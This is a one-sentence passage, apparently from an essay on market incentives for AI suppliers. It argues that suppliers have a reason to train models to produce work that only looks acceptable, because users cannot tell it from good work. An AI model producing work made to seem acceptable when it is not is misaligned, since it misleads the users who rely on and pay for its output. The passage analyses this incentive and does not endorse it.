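The supplier then has a reason to improve the model, but also a reason to train it to produce work that only looks acceptable, because a user who cannot tell such work from good work will pay for both.
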